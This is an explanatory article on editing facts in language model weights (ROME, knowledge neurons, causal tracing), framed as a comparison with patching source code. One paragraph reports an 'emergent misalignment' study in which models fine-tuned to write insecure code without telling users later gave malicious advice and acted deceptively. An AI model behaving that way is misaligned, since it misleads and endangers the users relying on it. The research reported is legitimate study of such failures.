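# Weight editing in language models compared with patching source code

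## What would patching a language model like source code require?

Weight editing is a way to correct a trained language model without retraining it. A language model predicts how a text continues using billions of stored numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process has set. When the model answers a factual question incorrectly, a weight editor computes a change to a small, chosen part of the weights so that the model gives the right answer. Researchers also call this model editing or knowledge editing. They often describe it in terms of software maintenance, where a programmer fixes a fault by patching a few lines of source code.

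A very small patch is enough to set the standard. Suppose a program has a function that converts days into seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, but the programmer swapped two digits and typed 84,600:

```
def days_to_seconds(days):
    return days * 84600
```

A language model can contain an error of about the same size. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. One word needs to change, but the model has no line where "astronomy" appears next to Millikan's name.

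A programmer who puts the two digits back in order can normally count on six things:

1. Someone can locate the fault. A text search, or a debugger that steps through a failing calculation, leads to one line.
2. The fix holds on every path that reaches it. The login timer, the backup schedule and the billing page all call the same function, so all of them get the right number.
3. Code that does not depend on the function behaves exactly as before. Customer names still sort alphabetically.
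4. Whatever refers to the value sees the new one. A second function that works out the seconds in a week by calling the first becomes correct although nobody touched it.
5. Patches stack. If a colleague repairs another line on the same day, version-control software merges the two changes, and if both people changed the same line it stops and marks the conflict.
6. People can review the change and undo it. A reviewer sees the old line beside the new one, and a single command restores the old one.

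Programmers do not always get all of this. *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022) cites earlier research on four large operating systems, in which at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. The developers and reviewers responsible usually did not know the code well enough. Locating a fault can also be hard. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) graded 5,043 Linux kernel bugs by difficulty and put 66.4 percent in the easy tier. The hardest 1 percent, however, took a median of 249.5 days to resolve and needed 74 changed lines across five files. Among 1,099 bugs whose patches went through several versions, correctness problems prompted revisions in 25.4 percent of cases, and incomplete fixes did so in 16.5 percent.

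Some source code patches cause new problems. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes the repair of a security flaw, CVE-2018-7191. The first patch added a check that rejected most valid device names, which made a denial-of-service attack possible, and a later patch had to correct it. The paper advises vendors to test that the original attack no longer works, that normal functions survive, and that the fix has introduced no new bugs. A weight edit can therefore have flaws and still deserve comparison with a patch, as long as it does about as well as ordinary software maintenance and people can find and repair its failures.

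### How a language model arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, meaning a long list of numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state. A stack of similar blocks, which researchers usually call layers, then revises the hidden states one layer at a time. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

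$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Each layer keeps its input and adds two terms to it, $a$ and $m$. Attention produces $a$ by moving information between positions in the text. In the prompt "Robert Millikan's area of work is", attention lets the hidden state at "is" draw on the hidden states at "Robert" and "Millikan". In GPT models, attention draws only on earlier positions. The feed-forward (MLP) layer produces $m$ and processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

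After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Factual answers are produced by this same process of next-word prediction. For example, the output identifies Millikan as an astronomer if "astronomy" gets a high probability at the point where the text should name his field.

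The weights are the entries of all these matrices. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares training to turning many knobs a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. No person chooses the position of any one knob, so if the weights do hold something like a record of Millikan's profession, somebody has to find where it is.

### What counts as a successful edit

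Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The Millikan edit would replace (Robert Millikan, field of work, astronomy) with (Robert Millikan, field of work, physics). Researchers use four measures to judge how well such an edit worked.

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, here "Robert Millikan's area of work is". Generalization is how often it gives the new answer to rewordings, such as "The science to which Robert Millikan devoted himself was". Specificity, or locality, is how well the edit preserves the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. For example, the model must still say that Edwin Hubble was an astronomer. A ripple effect is a change in another fact that the edit logically requires. If Millikan was a physicist, the answer to "Did Millikan and Einstein work in the same science?" must change from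 no to yes. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) lists much the same set as the standard measures, with "reliability" for efficacy and "portability" for the tests that cover ripple effects.

The list addresses only three of the six properties of a patch. Efficacy and generalization bear on whether the fix works on every path, specificity on whether everything else stays the same, and ripple effects on whether dependent facts change to match. None of the four shows whether anyone found the fault's true location, whether multiple edits work together, or whether a reviewer could check an edit.

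Scoring edits also needs care. Researchers mostly test editors by inserting falsehoods, because a model may already give a true correction a fairly high probability, which makes the edit too easy. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 such cases, including the claim that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. They measure efficacy by whether the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and generalization by the same comparison on reworded prompts. For specificity, they take nearby subjects for whom the old answer is true and count how often it remains more probable than the new one. The baseline scores, from unedited GPT-2 XL, are 22.2 percent on efficacy, 24.7 percent on generalization and 78.1 percent on specificity. The test is lenient because the new answer can become more probable than the old one without being the word the model would print. Another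 benchmark they used, zsRE, is stricter and requires the new answer to be the most probable of all.

zsRE is the weaker of the two benchmarks for measuring specificity. It checks facts drawn from a very large pool, but an edit is most likely to damage facts closely related to the one it changes. When Meng and colleagues used two older editors, KE and MEND, to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model also began to describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. Checking a randomly chosen fact would probably have missed that error.

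### Why change the weights at all

Other ways of improving a model's answer resemble a patch less closely than weight editing does. One is to retrain the model from scratch on corrected data, which *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) rejects as too expensive. The software equivalent would be rewriting the whole program to change one constant.

Fine-tuning takes less compute than retraining from scratch because it continues the training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. In its basic form, it trains the model to give the new answer but does nothing to preserve its other answers. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Efficacy reached 100 percent, but specificity fell from 83.0 to 10.3 percent, meaning that the model now also preferred the new answer on most prompts about neighbouring subjects.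 Limiting how far any weight could move raised specificity to 78.6 percent but reduced generalization from 96.6 to 47.9 percent.

The side effects of narrow training can reach well beyond neighbouring facts. Schneier, in *"Emergent Misalignment" in LLMs*, reproduces the abstract of a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on prompts unrelated to programming. The experiment trained in a bad habit rather than a single fact, so it is weak evidence of how much harm one small correction does.

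Changing the prompt has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the weights as they were. If someone writes "Robert Millikan was a physicist" above every question, the model will probably answer correctly, but the error returns as soon as the note is missing. This is like passing the right number by hand on every call to a faulty function. Sinitsin and colleagues similarly object to a lookup table that overrules the model on known problem inputs, because its corrections do not carry over to paraphrases. Later systems that keep corrections outside the weights are more capable than such a table, but they also leave the stored error in place.

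A weight edit is made once, in the model itself, and every copy of the edited model includes it. Sinitsin and colleagues described the aim in software terms, as a way to "patch a mistake" on one input without affecting the model's behaviour on others. They explained that this is difficult because, in most networks, each prediction depends on all the parameters, so a change made for one input can spoil the predictions for others.

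"Editable Neural Networks" defines an editor as a function that takes the weights $\theta$ and a constraint $l_e$ and returns new weights $\hat{\theta}$ for which $l_e(\hat{\theta}) \leq 0$. In a classification task, the constraint holds exactly when the desired label is the most probable. The editor must satisfy the constraint (reliability), change other predictions as little as possible (locality) and require little computation (efficiency). The paper's method, Editable Training, prepares a network for editing during training. It makes trial edits of up to ten small steps and penalizes the network when an edit fails or changes other predictions.

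Their first test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They made 1,000 separate edits, each forcing a random label onto one test image, and measured how much the error rate on the whole test set changed.

| Network and editor | Error before edits | Edits that succeeded | Average shift in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, plain gradient descent | 6.3% | 98.8% | 3.8 points |
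| Ordinary training, better optimizer, one group of layers | 6.3% | 100% | 1.77 points |
| Editable Training, same optimizer and layers | 6.31% | 100% | 0.86 points |
| Editable Training with more weight on locality | 7.19% | 100% | 0.65 points |

Changing one answer was easy, but edits disturbed other answers to varying degrees, and the final reduction in this disturbance came with a worse classifier. The choice of layers also mattered. Plain gradient descent shifted the error by 18.3 points when confined to the first group of layers and by 4.76 when confined to the last. These results are for image labels and do not transfer directly to facts in a language model. Sinitsin and colleagues also tested each edit separately, so the experiment could not show whether multiple edits can be combined.

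Software engineers have since tested this family of methods more broadly. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 of them, including Editable Training, and checked for regressions, which are inputs the model handled correctly before the fix and incorrectly after it. No method had the best fixing performance and improved accuracy while also preserving robustness, fairness and compatibility with the earlier version. The methods also worked less well on more complex models, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to repair a large language model.

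*Tree-Ising* (2026) describes "weight-space programming", in which a language model reads another network's parameters, diagnoses a failure and writes a fix into the weights. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space Without Gradient Training?* (2026) found that such an agent can select effective repairs for controlled faults, although fixed and scripted methods did about as well under several conditions.

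### Grown, not crafted

The comparison with source code makes weight editing look better than it is in one respect, because a programmer patches text that someone wrote for people to read, and a model's weights have no such text behind them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasize this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a critical review, quotes the central line: "engineers failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it."

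*Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the book's companion site, explains that AI engineers do write ordinary, intelligible code, but that this code adjusts the numbers that make up the AI. The page concludes that "lack of understanding constrains engineering." Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, writes that engineers can read the logic of traditional software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviours they encode.

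"Grown, not crafted" can be read as a claim that nobody designed the weights and nobody can say what most of them do. This would still be true if weight editing succeeded completely, just as a gardener can graft a branch without knowing much plant biochemistry.

The phrase can also be read as a stronger, practical claim that people cannot repair a grown system piece by piece as they repair a program. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) expresses the worry that people cannot repair chatbots because they cannot repair technology they do not understand. Successful weight editing would count against this claim, because people would be repairing a model piece by piece with only a very partial understanding of the whole.

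Yudkowsky and Soares do not go quite that far. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also on the companion site, describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce in which a small Llama model maintained that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong internal activity associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, and when they suppressed it the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded this as the first time he had seen anyone "directly debug an LLM thought", but added that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. The fix also changed the numbers computed while the model runs, not the weights, so it was not yet a patch in the sense of the days-to-seconds function.

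Their position allows for single repairs, so one more corrected fact would hardly count against it. Maintaining thousands of corrections like Millikan's in one model would count against it, provided that the consequences of each correction were in place, neighbouring facts were intact, and a record let someone remove any one correction.

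## Where in the network is a fact stored?

A programmer who repairs `days_to_seconds` starts by finding the line with the wrong number. The same approach would work for a language model if each fact sat in a small group of weights that researchers could identify. Researchers who use locate-and-edit methods make roughly this assumption, and they look for facts mainly in the feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

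### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each feed-forward layer works like a table of memories. Leaving out constant terms, they wrote the layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector for one position in the text, $K$ and $V$ are the layer's two matrices, and $f$ is the function applied between them, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $K$ is a key $k_i$, and the matching row of $V$ is its value $v_i$. The layer multiplies $x$ with each key, which gives a large number when the two vectors point in similar directions, and $f$ turns each result into a coefficient. The layer then multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results, so it returns a weighted mixture of many values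 instead of the single record a database lookup would return.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues randomly picked ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model. For each key, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that produced the highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the retrieved texts. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. Patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly about wording, while those in layers 10 to 16 were more about meaning. Only one student labelled each key, so the labels depend on individual judgement.

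The researchers also converted each value vector into probabilities over the vocabulary, as the model does with its final hidden state, to see which words the value promotes. One value in layer 15 gave the highest probability to "part", which was the next word in 92 percent of the 50 texts that most strongly activated its key. Such close matches were rare. In layers 1 to 10, a value's top word almost never matched the next word in the text that most strongly activated its key. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5 percent of the time, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. The lower layers may represent words differently, in which case this conversion would not work on them.

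A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's memories. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single memory in it. These results support the view that feed-forward layers detect patterns and adjust the prediction accordingly, but they do not show that a fact such as Robert Millikan's profession is stored in its own row.

Researchers now use the word "key" in two ways, which *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) calls the per-neuron and per-layer views. In the per-neuron view, a key is one row of the first matrix, as in the formula above. In the per-layer view, which Meng and colleagues adopted, the key is the whole vector of coefficients that enters the second matrix, and the value is the vector that matrix returns. A fact could involve thousands of rows and still have a single per-layer key, so an editor could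 change what the second matrix returns for that key without finding a row that holds the fact.

Researchers still use the per-neuron view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares individual memories favourably with a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network trained to split a model's internal activity into readable features.

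### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to trace facts to single neurons. A neuron here is one entry in the vector between a feed-forward layer's two matrices. Their model was BERT, which fills in blanks, and it has 12 layers with 3,072 such neurons in each. They gave it queries like "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored every neuron by its contribution to the correct answer:

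$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

In this formula, $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. The researchers raised the activation from zero to normal in 20 steps, measured how strongly the probability responded at each step, and added up the responses. As written, the integral equals the probability with the neuron at its normal level minus the probability with it switched off.

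For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20 percent of the highest score. They then discarded those that did not recur across most rewordings of the fact, since a neuron that reacts to only one phrasing probably has little to do with the fact itself. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. But they had adjusted the recurrence cutoff until the average for each relation fell between two and five, so the small number is partly a result of their settings and does not by itself show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

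The interventions are better evidence. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17 percent. For neurons chosen only because they were highly active, zeroing lowered the probability by 1.47 percent and doubling lowered it by 1.27 percent. The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts shared an average of 1.23 neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they did not.

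The neurons clearly influence the answer, but the model can usually produce it without them. If the correct answer had a probability of 60 percent, a 29 percent drop would leave it at about 43 percent. Deleting the return line in `days_to_seconds` would stop the function from returning any answer.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They looked for the neurons behind BERT's choice between singular ("this", "that") and plural ("these", "those") before a noun, and found one neuron for each. The plural neuron appeared for every word pair containing "these" or "those". These grammatical patterns were about as concentrated as facts by the measures Dai and colleagues had used, and their neurons lay in the same upper layers.

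Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "several" and "both", less likely. It also affected "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often appears with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons track which words tend to occur together. Switching them off changed the model's preferred choice in at most 5.2 percent of cases. For facts, the paper cites earlier tests in which edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded 1.66 to 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

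Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers therefore store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of this argument rests on a philosophical conception of knowledge that is not needed to repair a model. A programmer can correct a constant for the length of a day without deciding whether the program knows how long a day is. Similarly, if BERT links Ireland to Dublin through a word pattern, changing the pattern would change the answer. Their results on unreliable edits are a more serious problem, because a location is of little use for repairs if changing it usually leaves the output as it was.

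### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a different method, called causal tracing, to find where a model carries the information that an answer needs. It compares three runs on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model will now probably answer incorrectly.
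3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved hidden state, at one position and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored state carries information that matters for the answer. The indirect effect of a state measures how much of the probability comes back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

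Here $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the correct answer in the corrupted run, and the other term is its probability after the researchers restore the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. They repeat the third run for every position and layer to map which states matter most.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. This peak at the subject was a new finding. Restoring states just before the answer, in the last layers, also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its output there.

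They then tested the feed-forward and attention parts of each layer separately. Restoring feed-forward contributions at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also restored early hidden states while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that position corrupted. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Information about the subject apparently has to pass through the middle feed-forward layers before it can help produce the answer.

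Meng and colleagues inferred from this that the middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and return facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. To test this, they built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the second matrix of one middle feed-forward layer. They needed an editing test because causal tracing restores hidden states without changing the weights, so it can show where information about Seattle passes during one computation but not which weights supplied it.

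Dai and colleagues found most of the neurons they identified in BERT's top layers, while the peak in GPT-2 XL was in the middle layers. These findings could both be right, because the two studies looked at different stages of the computation in different kinds of model. Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, whereas the peak in GPT-2 XL was at the subject.

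Later studies have reproduced the tracing result on newer models, with exceptions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in all four models tested, some of which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Disabling feed-forward layers pointed to the same early site. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but found that attention mattered more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The 2026 study found an additional attention effect in Qwen's early layers, but Qwen's main site was still in the feed-forward layers. It is therefore risky to edit all transformers in the same way.

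Individual facts do not always follow the average pattern. Niu and colleagues found that many factual prompts did not produce two distinct sites. Benz and colleagues traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL under different wordings. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" led to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. The third prompt arguably asks about something else, but two plain statements of the Space Needle's location also led to different layers, 18 and 14. A debugger would be of little use if it gave a different line number each time someone reworded the bug report. However, these few demonstrations cannot show how common the problem is in language models.

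### Does the traced layer make the best target?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact helps to choose the layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the feed-forward layers and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one at a time. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

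$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Edits generally did not work better at layers with a stronger tracing effect, although they should if facts are stored where tracing finds them. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse when the tracing effect was stronger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores across all the edits, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, including in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

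One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME worked at nearly every layer tested. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. Scores at the earlier layers varied too little for any measure to predict much about which was best, and most of the effect of layer choice probably comes from the last layer.

Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with other editors and goals, and tracing was still a poor guide to where to edit. They used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, and two forms of constrained fine-tuning. They also tried erasing a fact and strengthening it, since knowing where a fact is should be especially useful for deleting it. Across these combinations, layer choice explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added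 at most 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing results best predicted editing success when the task closely resembled tracing. In this task, called fact forcing, the editor had to make the model give the correct answer even though noise had corrupted the subject. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing results explained an additional 3 percent of the variation in editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using them to choose a layer. The experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

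Meng and colleagues had also compared tracing with editing, but they first averaged the results over facts. Both averages pointed to roughly the same part of the network. Tracing can therefore help identify a reasonable default region to edit for a whole model, but Hase and colleagues showed that it gives almost no guidance about where to edit an individual fact.

### Recall takes several steps

The idea that a fact is stored in one place also fits poorly with research on how a model arrives at an answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and blocked parts of the computation to see what stopped working.

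"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" reports that the model first builds up a detailed description of the subject at its last token. Converting this hidden state into words for "Iron Man" produced "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark", among others. Typically, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Cancelling the output of ten early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30 percent. So far, this supports Meng and colleagues.

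Next, information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the final position of the prompt. Attention in the middle and upper layers then draws the answer from the description of the subject. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in those layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's contribution to the final position. The figure for feed-forward layers was 31.3 percent.

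Attention does more here than copy a finished answer. On average, the correct word ranked about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state before attention brought it to the top. In 30.2 percent of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, linked the subject to the answer. An editor that changes only feed-forward weights would not change these links. The numbers are approximate because converting internal vectors into words is unreliable in early layers, and the test of attention heads used the initial word vectors instead of the richer hidden states that the heads receive.

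Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested two more recent models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 prompts each to find which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first took the subject's hidden state after one layer and copied it into all later layers, so that those layers could not change it. The earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the answer "German" was the point after which the subject needed no further processing.

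They then looked for earlier layers that the model could skip. To skip a layer, they replaced its hidden states with those from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", that layer's processing of Merkel was unnecessary. The remaining layers formed a minimal path, meaning that skipping any of them would lose the answer. In a second search, which could continue into deeper layers, they looked for alternative paths.

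| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of main path, counting the initial word vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

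Most facts needed several layers, and about four in five had another path that also led to the answer. For roughly a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still gave the correct answer. Two-thirds of LLaMA's main paths skipped no layers, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than LLaMA. The paths consist of whole layers, including attention, so they do not show how much of a fact is in the feed-forward weights.

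It is unclear how much the alternative paths matter in practice. They appeared when Hochman and colleagues interfered with the computation, and the researchers say the model may not use them in ordinary operation. Their depth also depended on the method. LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 13.93 on average when the researchers fed misleading information into the skipped layers, and at layer 17.73 when they did not. But there may be many more paths, because the search stopped at the first one it found within each limit. Hochman and colleagues call the common view that specific feed-forward layers hold the facts "simplistic and misleading".

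### What "located" can mean

When a programmer uses a debugger to find the faulty constant in `days_to_seconds`, they learn both that this line produces the error and that changing it will remove the error. In a language model, researchers have to establish these separately. They use causal tracing to find states that carry information about a fact, and editing experiments to find weights they can edit to change the model's answer. Hase and colleagues concluded that the two methods answer different questions.

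They suggest that edits work at layers where tracing finds little because a model builds up information gradually, and a strong enough change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A programmer could do something similar by leaving 84,600 in the function and correcting the result just before it returns. Every caller would get the right number, but the wrong constant would still be in the code.

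Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation. If recall needs several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere. They did not edit any weights, so this remains a hypothesis.

An example from Benz and colleagues fits both explanations. GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" became the leading candidate at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was in the lead by layer 24. The edit looks more like a strong signal added to the usual process than a replacement of one stored birthplace with another, since a replacement should have taken the lead at about the same layer as the original answer. However, the example covers only one fact in one model.

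Defenders of the original account can accept much of this. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact, which would explain why ROME works at so many of them. They based this partly on earlier research in which reordering a transformer's layers made little difference. Hase and colleagues cite contrary research in which arbitrarily swapping layers badly damaged a model, so they find it surprising that the choice of layer matters so little.

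Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with usefully drawing attention to the last token of the subject, since ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets another. Niu and colleagues reject the suggestion from Hase and colleagues that understanding a model better may not help people change it. They blame the poor results so far on a narrow focus on feed-forward layers.

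An editing method can change a model's answer without locating every place the fact is stored. One layer where a change to the weights produces the new answer is enough, and the experiments with ROME suggest that a model has many such layers. Producing the new answer does not show that the old fact is gone, however. If attention heads or deeper layers can still supply it, a prompt that relies on them more heavily might bring the old answer back.

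## How does an editor write a new fact into the weights?

To make GPT-2 XL describe Robert Millikan as a physicist, ROME needs a key for his name, a value that produces the new answer, and a change to one layer's second matrix that connects the two. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL at layer 18, near the middle of the region that causal tracing had identified. One edit took about two seconds on a single graphics processor.

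### The key and the value

ROME takes the key $k$, the vector entering the second matrix, at the last token of the subject, which here is the end of "Millikan". Words before the name change this vector, so ROME averages it over several short random texts that each end with the name. An appendix lists twenty such texts, half five tokens long and half ten. Without these texts, a combined score for efficacy, generalization and specificity fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

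A GPT model computes the key at the end of "Robert Millikan", before it processes the words that show whether the prompt is about his work or his birthplace, so the key contains almost nothing about the question. Every prompt that begins with his name produces the same key. This helps the edit work on reworded prompts, but it also means that "Robert Millikan was born in" retrieves the new value.

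The value $v$ therefore has to supply the new answer for one relation and preserve everything else the model associates with Millikan. ROME finds it by gradient descent, the same procedure of repeated small adjustments that trains a model, but it adjusts only one vector and leaves the weights alone. It substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the layer's output at the end of the name, runs the remaining layers, and adjusts $z$ to reduce

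$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt for the edit, $x_j$ is one of the random texts, $o^*$ is the new answer, and $P_z$ is the model's probabilities with $z$ in place. The sum gets smaller as "physics" becomes more likely. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much $z$ changes the model's probabilities for what follows $p'$, the prompt "Robert Millikan is a", so it penalizes vectors that change what kind of thing the subject is. The search takes at most 20 steps.

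Meng and colleagues call such a change "essence drift", and the penalty does not always prevent it. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used Sonic Drift 2 for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The larger GPT-J still treated it as a game after the same edit.

### The smallest change to the matrix

The layer's second matrix, $W$, currently returns $Wk$ for Millikan's key, so the residual is $r = v - Wk$. In `days_to_seconds`, the residual would be 1,800 for an input of one day. Many matrices would return $v$ for $k$, and ROME uses the one that least changes the layer's outputs for the keys it already stores.

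Put those stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. The problem is then

$$\text{minimize } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k = v$$

The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of all squared errors. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best fit to the stored pairs, which means that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. The requirement $W'k = v$ adds one term to this equation, so that $W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k^{\top}$, where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting one equation from the other and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$ gives

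$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{\top}$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ isolates the change, and the requirement that $W'k = v$ fixes $\Lambda$. The result is ROME's update:

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

$C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, a table of how strongly each pair of entries tends to be large together. Nobody can list the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 vectors collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They sampled every token in the articles, including those outside names. How well the estimate protects old facts depends on how well Wikipedia text represents what the layer stores.

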